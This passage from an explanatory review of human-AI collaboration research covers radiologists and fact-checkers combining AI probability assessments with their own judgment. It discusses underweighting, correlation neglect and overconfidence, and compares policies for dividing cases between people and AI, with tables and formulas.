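This holds generally for people who make only the second mistake. If d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1, a person always ends up between their own estimate and the right answer. If the AI changes their decision, it would have changed an ideal reasoner's decision in the same way. They miss some of the AI's benefit, but seeing its prediction can't make them worse off on average. The proof works only if d is exactly 1, and the estimate for the theory with underweighting alone is 1.02. In the theory that ignores overlap, d is 0.88, which separately does a little harm by raising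 a confident 5% to 7%.

Agarwal and colleagues used this difference to test the theories again. They sorted the unaided readings into three groups by how the AI's prediction should move someone who ignores the overlap. In the first group, that person would move in the right direction without going too far, so the AI should help. In the second, they would move in the wrong direction, as in the example, so the AI should harm. In the third, they would move in the right direction but might overshoot. The table shows the change in distance from the panel's verdict in percentage points, where negative numbers are improvements.

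| Expected effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed change | Predicted if radiologists ignore overlap | Predicted from underweighting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| Could do either | 52% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Harms | 23% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

Underweighting alone predicts that accuracy would improve in every group, but it got worse in two of them. The theory that ignores overlap correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups. It predicts the sizes poorly, and the observed improvement in the first group is about five times the predicted one. Because the groups depend on the radiologist's unaided answer, regression to the mean may have exaggerated the observed changes.

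The researchers considered one other explanation, that radiologists raise their probabilities when the AI finds something but never lower them, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing a disease. This could explain the harm from uncertain predictions, but not the benefit when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, because radiologists lowered their probabilities in those cases.

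### Which cases should go to the AI

If radiologists often do no better with the AI than without it, a hospital might do better by dividing the cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They used the errors each made in the experiment, so the calculation does not depend on the estimates of b and d or on which theory is right.

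The best choice has the lowest total cost, counting both errors and the radiologist's time. The researchers set the cost of that time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid, and the cost of the AI at zero. They measured errors in units of missed diagnoses, and used the radiologists' own recommendations to determine how much less a false alarm should count. Since nobody knows the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, they repeated the calculation for values from $1 to $100,000.

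If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At $100, a $10 reading by a radiologist is worthwhile only if it prevents errors equal to at least a tenth of a missed diagnosis, or 10 per 100 patients. Radiologists working alone made errors equal to 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 patients, so a reading would have to improve on the AI by nearly as much as the radiologists' entire error.

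As missed diagnoses become more expensive, the best policy involves radiologists more often, but never in more than 51% of cases. Most of those cases should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide alone when it is confident that the condition is absent. Seeing the prediction helps radiologists in these cases, but they still do worse than the AI alone, and it doesn't make them faster. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than it is, but seeing its prediction tends to make them less accurate. The policy that minimizes errors also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, because about half of the patients don't need a radiologist.

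There would never be a reason to hide the prediction from an ideal Bayesian reader, so the best policy would be very different. The share of cases that should go to such a reader instead of the AI alone rises steeply once a missed diagnosis costs more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the reader would reach the same decision and the $10 spent on the reader would be wasted. The policies for real and ideal readers differ only because of how people use the prediction, so the difference would shrink if people learned to use it better.

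A hospital couldn't adopt this policy as it stands, because the calculation deals with one condition at a time. If the AI handles one condition but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a dozen others, the radiologist saves very little time. The policy suits cases where the treating doctor wants to know about one particular condition. The estimates also come from only 324 patients, though the researchers smoothed them to avoid fitting the peculiarities of individual patients. They found a similar pattern for heart abnormalities and when they priced the radiologists' time by the minute.

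### How much depends on the details of the study

The most serious objection, raised earlier, is that the panel itself can be wrong. The researchers repeated their analysis with several other standards, including two built from the answers of the other radiologists in the experiment, who had read the X-rays either with the clinical history or without it. The last column of the table is the change in average error when radiologists with no clinical history saw the AI's predictions. Positive numbers mean they got worse.

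| Standard for the correct answer | Radiologists the AI beats | Change in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% | 78% | +0.3 |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 |
| Only cases where the panel was clear | 61% | +0.7 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.8 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 |

Whether the AI was better than most radiologists depends on who sets the standard. If the participants' colleagues set it, the AI is slightly below average, which would make some of the apparent underweighting reasonable. The finding that the AI did not help is more robust. The most favorable result, an improvement of only 0.6 points, came from using the panel's average probability directly instead of turning it into a yes or no. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the harm from uncertain predictions appears under all of these standards.

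The evidence that clinical history helps is weaker than the main result suggests. The benefit fell from 0.9 points to 0.4 in the cases where the panel was clear, and to 0.2 after the researchers calibrated the radiologists' answers. Neither of these lower figures is distinguishable from zero. The panel had also read the histories, which gives an advantage to radiologists who had seen them.

The AI is also old. CheXpert was an academic project from 2019, and developers have since built systems with much more data. The system in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) was first trained on 384,208 X-rays. The robustness checks can't show what radiologists would do with a better system. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists benefited more when the AI's predictions were closer to the truth, so a more accurate AI would probably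 have raised their average performance. Radiologists should also have given such an AI more weight, so the same b could mean a larger loss. In the delegation calculation, more cases would go to a better AI. Figures such as the 51% should therefore not be applied to current systems.

The radiologists also had little time to get used to the tool, although about 60% had worked with some kind of AI before. The second design partly tests whether this mattered, because its radiologists made 120 readings with the AI's predictions in total, over four sessions. The predictions' effect on their accuracy did not change significantly from one session to the next. Longer use may still change how radiologists respond to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system and found that they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings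 at first and 12% by the second year.

Only 14% of the participants were based in the United States, though all of them routinely read X-rays of US patients. Agarwal and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the Stanford radiologists' original reports on the same patients. For the two main conditions, both groups disagreed with the panel 19.4% of the time. Over a wider set of conditions, the two groups are about equal if uncertain wording in the original reports counts as a positive finding, and the participants are about 2 points worse if it counts as negative.

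The sample is narrower than the figure of 227 suggests. The estimates of b and d use only 68 radiologists, and about 69% of the observations behind them come from the 33 in the second design. Those 33 were all staff at VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam, and took part without payment. Their accuracy was close to that of the other participants, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar response to AI.

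Finally, the researchers did not commit to comparing the three theories before they saw the data. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered the second design in January 2022 and said it would help estimate a model of "automation bias or neglect," so the researchers were interested in weights from the start. But the registration did not specify the theories or the test for choosing between them, so the researchers could have picked a version that gave a clear result. The registration also listed all conditions with AI predictions as a primary group, while the main estimates use only two. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the comparison on that larger group, the theory that radiologists ignore overlap again did best, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 1.07. It also did best for the overall judgment of whether an X-ray was abnormal, with a b of 0.24 and a d of 0.89.

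## Counting shared evidence twice

Correlation neglect is treating two signals as separate evidence when they partly rest on the same information. This mistake best explained the radiologists' answers.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of some condition before anyone looks at the X-ray. A doctor and an AI each read the image and arrive at 82%. If both have extracted the same information, the AI's prediction adds nothing and the probability is still 82%. A doctor who treats the two readings as separate evidence multiplies odds of 4.6 to 1 by another 4.6 and ends up at 95%. Among 100 such patients, 18 don't have the condition, but this doctor expects only 5 without it. If the doctor operates whenever the probability is above 90%, all 100 will have surgery because the doctor counted the same evidence twice.

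### An experiment with known overlap

In radiology, nobody knows exactly how much the two readings overlap. Enke and Zimmermann avoided this problem in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by creating the overlap themselves. Participants in a Bonn laboratory estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate, and these were equally reliable and correct on average.

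Participants saw computer A's estimate directly and received three more numbers from "intermediaries." In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of computers B, C and D unchanged. In the other group, each intermediary reported the average of A's estimate and one of the other three.

In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw those numbers, and their average, 7.75, is the best answer. The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the three missing estimates by doubling each of the last three numbers and subtracting 12. A participant who just averaged the four numbers shown would answer 9.88, giving computer A five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

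The experimenters disclosed all of this to participants. The instructions published by Enke and Zimmermann show that participants had a diagram of who reported what and a worked example, and had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports correctly before they could start. They then had five minutes for each of ten tasks and could earn up to €10 for accuracy.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete neglect of the overlap). The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlap and 0.05 in the control group, with 47 people in each. For the largest container, the correct answer was about 38,900, the average of the numbers on the screen was 25,600, and the median answer was 32,000.

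Most people were near one extreme or the other, however. In a statistical model with two types of people, 17% were close to the correct answer and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. In an earlier version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) found less neglect among people with better school grades and higher intelligence test scores.

The table shows the median score in several versions of the experiment.

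| Version | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 |
| Three times the pay | 0.65 |
| Different payment rule, framing and distribution of numbers | 0.39 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Tasks with and without overlap, in alternation | 0.02 |
| Advice to work out the average of the four computers' estimates | 0.00 |
| Fewer computers | 0.00 |

Higher pay made people spend more time on the tasks without improving their answers, so they probably weren't neglecting the overlap to save effort. They could also do the arithmetic. When intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5, nearly everyone corrected for it. When machines added a known number to the overlapping reports, people subtracted it but still ignored the overlap. The main difficulty seems to be noticing that the overlap matters. The hints didn't work for everyone. The hint about the intermediaries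 lowered the average score from 0.62 to about 0.25, so some people still made large errors.

A more realistic test gave less encouraging results. In 2012, Enke and Zimmermann asked people to forecast German economic growth after reading newspaper articles. One article reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Some participants also read an article about a forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes. The median estimate was 0.82% among people who read only the first article and 1.1% among those who read both. It was also 1.1% when people who read both were reminded that the institute had taken part in the joint forecast.

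Doctors have a harder problem than either group, because noticing the overlap wouldn't tell them how large it is.

### When the AI should lower the doctor's estimate

Counting evidence twice can also move people in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example of a radiologist who estimated 60% and an AI that estimated 30%. Suppose the base rate is 10%, so the AI's 30% has a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Treating it as separate evidence raises the radiologist's odds from 1.5 to 5.8, a probability of 85%. But if the AI used the same image, its lower estimate may be a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs.

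The right answer depends on how closely the two readings are related. To calculate it, suppose the doctor summarizes the image as a number h, and the AI summarizes it as a number a. Within each group of patients, those with the condition and those without it, each number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups' averages differ by mH for the doctor and mA for the AI, so mH and mA measure the strength of the two signals. Let r be the correlation between h and a within each group.

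If we place zero halfway between the two groups, the log-likelihood ratio is mH·h for the doctor's number alone and mA·a for the AI's alone. Once we know h, we expect an AI number of r·h + (mA − r·mH)/2 if the patient has the condition and r·h − (mA − r·mH)/2 if not, with a variance of 1 − r² in both cases. The log-likelihood ratio of the AI's number, given the doctor's, is therefore

(mA − r·mH)(a − r·h) / (1 − r²).

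When the two signals are equally strong, this is positive only if a is greater than r·h. In the example, the AI's log-likelihood ratio (a) is 1.35 and the doctor's (h) is 2.60, so a is 0.52 times h. The AI's 30% is therefore evidence against the condition if the correlation (r) is above 0.52. The correct combined probability is 85% with a correlation of 0, 61% with 0.5 and 50% with 0.8.

### Is a low weight a sensible allowance for overlap?

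Someone who suspects that an AI is repeating what they already know might reasonably give it less weight. The same model shows how much less. Adding the doctor's own evidence, mH·h, to the expression above and collecting terms gives the correct multiplier on each signal's stand-alone evidence:

- for the AI, (1 − r·mH/mA) / (1 − r²);
- for the doctor, (1 − r·mA/mH) / (1 − r²).

If the AI is at least as informative as the doctor, mH/mA is at most 1. For any correlation r of zero or more, the AI's multiplier is then at least (1 − r)/(1 − r²) = 1/(1 + r), which is at least one half. By the same reasoning, the doctor's multiplier is at most 1/(1 + r). A doctor who allows for overlap with an equally good or better AI should therefore reduce the weight on their own evidence at least as much as the weight on the AI's.

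The radiologists' estimated weights, 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on themselves, don't fit this description. In this model, those weights would be correct if r were 0.62 and the AI's signal were 74% as strong as the radiologist's. Since the AI's AUC was 0.85, that would require a radiologist with an AUC of 0.92, higher than the 0.88 achieved by the formula that combined both. Overlap alone can't justify such a low weight on the AI, at least if the panel's verdicts are a good standard.

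However, after calibrating the radiologists' reports, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights of 0.60 and 0.64, which are very close to the correct weights for two equally strong signals with a correlation of 0.61. The match is only approximate because the weight of 0.64 also applies to the base rate, which the model leaves at full weight. By these estimates, the radiologists may have discounted the AI by about the right amount on average.

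We also can't infer from the weights whether the radiologists noticed the overlap, because in this model even a perfect reasoner would multiply the two pieces of stand-alone evidence by constants below 1. Uncertain AI predictions moved the radiologists in the wrong direction, which is better evidence that they missed the overlap, although taking the displayed percentages literally could also explain this.

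Reducing only the weight on the AI is a poor correction for individual patients. In the last example, a doctor who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own full weight goes from 60% to 68%. This is much better than 85%, but the right answer is below 60%, and any positive weight on the AI raises the estimate. The doctor can reach the right answer only by also becoming less sure of their own reading.

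### What happens as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues study how correlation neglect affects the choice between a person, an AI and a person assisted by an AI. In their model, the task is to estimate a quantity, such as a child's bone age, and the loss is the expected squared error. The precision (1 divided by the squared typical error) of what everyone knows before looking at the case is τ0, the precision of the human's own evidence is τH, and the precision of the AI's evidence is τA. The overlap, λ, is again the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

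The person in the model knows how precise each estimate is but thinks the two are independent. If T is the sum of the three precisions, the expected squared errors are:

- 1/(τ0 + τH) for the human alone;
- 1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone;
- 1/T + 2λτA/T² for the human with the AI.

The 1/T in the last line is the error the person would have if the estimates really were independent, and the rest is the cost of the overlap. Comparing the first and last lines shows that the AI helps the person only if

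τA > (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1).

When λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. When λ is above one half, a weak AI does harm because it repeats more evidence than it adds.

Comparing the last two lines shows that the AI alone does better than the person with the AI when τA exceeds

[τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / (4λ).

The person with the AI is the best choice when τA is between these two thresholds. This range doesn't exist if λ is above ½ + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)), because the AI then becomes better than the person before it becomes useful to them. The table shows the three patterns when τ0 and τH are both 1, where that limit is 0.75. Its entries are values of τA, so an entry of 1 means the AI is exactly as good as the person.

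| Overlap (λ) | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In the middle row, the AI helps only when its information reduces error by more than correlation neglect increases it. When τA is 0.4, an ideal reasoner could use the AI to reduce the expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.487, a gain of 0.013. Correlation neglect adds 0.023 to the error, so the person ends up at 0.510, worse than without the AI. When τA is 0.8, an ideal reasoner would gain 0.032, and correlation neglect adds 0.026 to the error. The person benefits slightly but loses about four fifths of the potential gain.

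These results assume that people give the AI all the weight its precision would deserve if it were independent. If they gave it only 0.26 of that weight, as the radiologists seemed to, their error with τA at 0.4 would be 0.489, close to the ideal 0.487, and a very weak AI would harm them only if the overlap were above 87%. So giving the AI a low weight can protect people quite well against double counting on average, especially when the AI is weaker than the person. The radiologists' AI was not weak, yet their accuracy didn't improve on average. Their evidence may have overlapped very heavily with the AI's, or they may have made other mistakes that the model leaves out, such as misreading the displayed percentages.

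Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. But this depends on how much information the AI can get. If a doctor learns a lot from examining patients and the AI has only their scans, the AI may run out of useful clues before it reaches the threshold. In their model, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves because the AI draws its clues at random from a pool of accessible information, but in practice the overlap can change. New sensors could give the AI information that people lack, and developers could train it to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

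### Do people keep making the mistake?

The prediction also depends on people never learning to account for the overlap. With τA at 1.2 and an overlap of 0.67, the AI alone has an expected squared error of 0.455, a person who neglects the overlap has 0.470, and an ideal reasoner with the AI has 0.438. So someone who learned to use the AI properly would still be worth including. Amin and colleagues leave this learning to future work.

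Some of the evidence supports their assumption. Enke and Zimmermann found no improvement over the ten container tasks, but participants received no feedback between them. The researchers also ran a market experiment in which people traded assets worth the number of items in the container. After each round, traders learned the true value and their own profit. Median neglect among traders with overlapping information was 0.69, about the same as without a market, and neither beliefs nor prices moved toward the correct values over time.

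But this feedback was hard to learn from. In the task where the correct calculation gave 7.75 and ignoring the overlap gave 9.88, the true number was 10. Ignoring the overlap gave the closer answer in four of the ten rounds, so a trader would have needed many more rounds to learn from the results alone that it was a mistake. A doctor who learns only whether each patient had the disease faces a similar problem.

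Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel suggest another reason such errors last. In their experiments, people who had a wrong idea of how the situation worked were more likely to keep making mistakes, because that idea made them confident in their first answers and less likely to engage with feedback. Someone who has never considered that the AI's evidence might overlap with their own has little reason to look for signs of overlap.

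People can account for correlation better when they see it for themselves. Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) asked people to divide money between two assets. Participants who read a description of the possible joint returns neglected the correlation between the assets, while those who drew samples of the returns adjusted their investments in the right direction when the correlation changed. Correlated returns are a different problem from correlated sources of information, but the container experiment with alternating tasks had a similar result. Its participants got no feedback, yet seeing tasks with and without overlap brought the median error close to zero.

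## Fact-checkers: overconfidence, distrust of the AI and the best split of cases

Double counting is less of a risk when a person and an AI have different information. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants could search the web, while the AI had no internet access and relied on what it had learned in training. The correlation between their assessments was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Participants still did worse than the AI when the AI was confident. The researchers wanted to know which statements people should check, but their data also help explain why people used the AI badly.

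### The task

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims that annotators wrote from passages and tables in Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as true, false or impossible to settle from the evidence. The researchers dropped the unsettled claims, those with language errors and those whose truth changes over time, such as claims about people's ages. Of the 41,969 that remained, 65.4% were true.

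The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as the next word of its answer. They sorted these raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin, which calibrated the assessments.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 US adults from the survey platform Prolific each assessed 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability on a slider. An answer above 50% counted as "true," and after each answer they learned whether they were right. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. Before starting, they answered questions to check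 whether they understood that the AI was calibrated.

Participants used outside sources for 64% of the statements, spent about 47 seconds on each statement and classified 73.5% correctly. Always following the AI would have given them nearly the same accuracy, 73.3%, but they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

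V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an AI assessment of x. The AI alone would classify max(x, 1−x) of those statements correctly, or 76% when the assessment is 24%. Accuracy is highest when people decide the cases where V(x) is greater than max(x, 1−x) and the AI decides the rest.

| AI assessment (x) | People who see it, V(x) | AI alone, max(x, 1−x) |
|---|---|---|
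| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People and the AI did equally well at assessments of about 33% and 69%. People did better than the AI between these points and worse outside them. The designer doesn't need to know why, because V(x) already reflects the combined effect of overconfidence, distrust and laziness.

The designer can also use V(x) to decide how much of the AI's information to show. Suppose half the statements in a group have an assessment of 24% and the other half 81%. People who see these figures will be right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If they know only that about 52% of the group is true, they will be right about 63% of the time. The exact figures help because V is convex, which means that the average of its values at two assessments is higher than its value at the average assessment. A statistical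 test did not reject convexity. V might not be convex if people stopped paying attention when the AI was confident. Participants did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its assessment was 50%, but this wasn't enough to make hiding the assessment worthwhile.

The main assumption behind these predictions is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A figure of 57% must have the same effect whether it is the AI's assessment of that particular statement or the average for a group of statements with assessments between 40% and 67%. If this holds, researchers can measure V once and use it to predict accuracy under any way of dividing the cases or disclosing the AI's assessments.

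### Testing five policies

The predictions in the table come from the first stage. The researchers then tested them on 2,000 new participants in September 2024. They had already fixed the policies and cut-offs in an August amendment to their analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024). Each participant assessed eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

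| Policy | AI decides alone | What people see for the rest | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split with AI help | Below 33% and above 69% | The exact assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Split without AI help | Below 40% and above 67% | "57%" every time | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People with AI help | Never | The exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People with a three-level signal | Never | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
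| People without AI help | Never | "65%" every time | 67.3% | 68.9% |

In the second and last rows, the percentage on the screen is just the share of true statements among those that people had to check.

The split with AI help was the most accurate policy. It beat people with AI help by 2.6 points and the AI alone by 1.6, so both the people and the AI contributed to its accuracy. But once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its assessments of the others added only 0.2 points. This gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to make a gain of even one point unlikely. Assessments between 33% and 69% are weak evidence, and V is nearly a straight line in that range, so people lose very little by seeing only the average.

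The split without help also took less human time. It averaged 16 seconds per statement over all statements, compared with 20 for the split with help and 45 when people decided every statement with the AI's assessment in view. An organization willing to automate the cases where the AI is confident can reasonably choose not to show people the AI's assessment for the rest.

AI help is still valuable if people must make every decision. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and the three-level signal worked as well as exact probabilities.

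The 0.2-point result also applies only when the AI's help is a probability. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar split at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. People can learn something about a particular sentence from such evidence that they can't learn from a probability close to 50%.

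### How good were the predictions?

The largest gap between a first-stage prediction and the observed result was 1.6 points. The close match for the two splits is less impressive because the researchers already knew how accurate the AI would be on its share, more than half of the statements. Together, the prediction errors were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01).

One of them came from people with AI help, who were less accurate in the second stage than in the first under the same policy. This is not evidence against the assumption behind V. The second-stage participants may have differed slightly, and they had more statements to get through under changing policies.

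The other notable miss does count against the assumption. People without AI help did better than V predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. V treats all of these statements as if they were as hard as one the AI assessed at 65%.

V still predicted much better than a common alternative, which assumes that people's accuracy on a group of statements doesn't depend on what the AI shows them. For the statements with the lowest of the three signals, observed accuracy was 73%. V had predicted 73%, and the alternative would have predicted 61%. For those with the highest signal, observed accuracy was 78%. V had predicted 79%, and the alternative would have predicted 74%.

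The researchers also tested whether a formula that combined the AI's assessment with the participant's could do better. They used the classifier that had shown how many errors came from bad updating, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The split with AI help was right 74.9% of the time and didn't require anyone to give a probability. The formula was about as accurate as the AI alone where the AI was confident, and about as accurate as the participants where the AI was uncertain.

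Setting different cut-offs for different people would also have added little. Participants who did well on the comprehension questions, worked harder or performed better on early statements had a higher V, but separate cut-offs for these groups would have raised the predicted accuracy of the split with AI help by at most 0.3 points. People and the AI are about equally accurate near a cut-off, so moving the cut-off slightly changes who decides a few cases but has little effect on the number of errors.

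### Overconfidence or distrust?

V(x) can show that people give the AI too little influence relative to their own evidence, but two different mistakes can produce this result. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a participant finds something online that should halve the odds. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, so the participant should still answer "true."

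An overconfident participant might divide the odds by five instead of two, end up at 44% and answer "false." Another participant might judge the online evidence correctly but distrust the AI and ignore it. This person would start from the base rate of 65%, end up at 49% and also answer "false."

To separate the two mistakes, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky needed to know how strong people's own evidence was. Participants who had seen the AI's assessment gave only one answer, which already combined that assessment with their own evidence. So the researchers used the answers that participants gave without AI help, after calibrating them to remove any overconfidence.

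They then estimated how this evidence varied with the truth of the statement, the AI's undisclosed assessment and the participant's effort. They used these estimates to simulate the evidence participants would have had on statements where they saw the AI's assessment, accounting for their lower effort on some of them.

Finally, the researchers matched evidence to answers by rank. They assumed that, among statements with the same AI assessment, people with the strongest evidence for "true" gave the highest answers, those with the next strongest gave the next highest, and so on. This produced an estimated answer for every combination of a person's own evidence and the AI's assessment, and the researchers compared these estimates with the Bayesian benchmark. People are overconfident if their answers change more with their own evidence than the benchmark does, and they neglect the AI if their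 answers change less with its assessment than the benchmark does.

A perfect Bayesian would have been 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the participants. Correcting only the participants' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting only their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. These gains add up to less than 2.2 points, partly because a perfect Bayesian also avoids errors that neither correction affects, such as a general lean toward "true" or "false."

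In the log-odds regression, participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6. Evidence that should double the odds therefore tripled them when it came from the participant and multiplied them by 1.7 when it came from the AI. Participants underweighted the AI slightly, but their main mistake was overweighting what they had found or thought they knew.

Simpler evidence also points to overconfidence. Statements that first-stage participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. Overconfidence was worst among participants who hadn't used outside sources.

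Reduced effort explains much less. Participants spent about 4 seconds less on a statement when they saw the AI's assessment, but the estimated quality of their own evidence hardly changed, except where the AI was confident that a statement was false.

The exact split between 1.7 and 0.1 is less certain than the overconfidence itself. The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. Matching by rank attributes all the variation in answers at a given AI assessment to differences in people's own evidence. But answers would also vary if some participants responded strongly to a confident AI and others ignored it, and the method could count some of that variation as overconfidence. Careless use of the slider could have a similar effect.

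People do seem to differ in this way. In the experiment on judging ages from photographs, Kovach and colleagues tested whether each participant had a point beyond which an AI recommendation they already agreed with stopped affecting them. Only 46.7% of participants did.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated the effect of exaggerating the AI's assessments to compensate for any tendency to overrate one's own evidence. Participants would see 100% whenever the true assessment was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less, with smaller distortions in between. Their accuracy would be 73.5% with honest figures and 74.7% if they took the exaggerated ones at face value. Once they learned what the exaggerated figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell a fairly confident assessment from a nearly certain one.

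### Why the radiologists looked different

The radiologists seemed to make the opposite mistake, putting a weight of about a quarter on the AI and nearly full weight on their own judgment. The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. Moehring, who worked on both studies, told Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that radiologists spend a lot of time making these judgments and learn how reliable their own signals are.

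But the two studies measured people's own evidence differently. The radiology regression compared each radiologist's answer after seeing the AI with their answer without it. A radiologist who was equally overconfident both times would get a weight of 1 on their own evidence, so the regression wouldn't detect the overconfidence. The fact-checking study calibrated people's unaided answers first, so overconfidence shows up as a weight above 1.

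The weight the radiologists gave their own evidence therefore doesn't by itself show that they judged it correctly. The idea that professionals distrust outside advice fits the estimates better, because the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than the fact-checkers' 0.8, although the radiologists' exact figure is uncertain. The groups also differed in their task, their AI and the feedback they received, so a proper test would have to give professionals and amateurs the same cases.

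### What happens with a better AI

Because V describes people, not a particular AI, the researchers could use it to predict how the best split would change as AI improved. For their August 2026 revision, they took 5,000 of the statements and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, for the probability that each was true. They calculated the accuracy of each policy from these assessments and the original V, without running a new experiment. The best split in the table automates the cases where the AI is confident and shows people the AI's assessment of the rest.

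| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with AI help | Best split | Share of statements for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still check 13.9% of the statements, but the gain in accuracy over full automation falls to 0.4 percentage points, from 2.3 with GPT-4o (the rounded figures in the table differ slightly). Most of the statements left to people have assessments near the cut-offs, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Out of 1,000 statements, people would spend about an hour and three quarters checking 139, at 45 seconds each, and would get about four more right than Sol would have.

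The effect of requiring people to make every decision also depends on the AI. People who saw GPT-4o's assessments were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people who saw Sol's would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, because they would override many more correct assessments.

Even the gain of 0.4 points may be too high, because the calculation assumes people would respond to Sol's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o was at 50%, participants reached 62%, probably in part because they could search the web and it couldn't. If Sol is still at 50% after searching the web, the statement is probably harder, and a person who runs the same searches may find nothing new. People might also come to trust a better AI more, which would change V in the range where they now override it too often.

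Mistakes in the database make it hard to know how accurate Sol is. When the researchers reviewed 50 random statements, they disagreed with the label on three and thought three more couldn't be settled. Those six are 12% of the sample, close to Sol's measured error rate of 13.6%. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's disagreements with the database and blamed a wrong or ambiguous label for 12 of them. If the same proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its true error rate would be about 5%, although 20 cases are too few to be confident of that. Participants were scored against the same labels, so V is probably too low as well. Some of the statements on which people seem to beat Sol may be ambiguous ones where they happened to agree with the annotator.

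The cut-offs of 33% and 69% are also specific to these participants, who were members of the public checking politically neutral claims for small payments. Professional fact-checkers would probably be more accurate on the uncertain statements and might override the AI less often when it was right. Both differences would widen the range of cases that should go to people. An organization could estimate V for its own staff from their past decisions if the staff saw calibrated AI assessments when deciding and someone later established the right answers.

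## Judges deciding with risk scores

Researchers could score the radiologists and the fact-checkers on every case because a panel or a database supplied the right answer. They can't do that with judges, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released.

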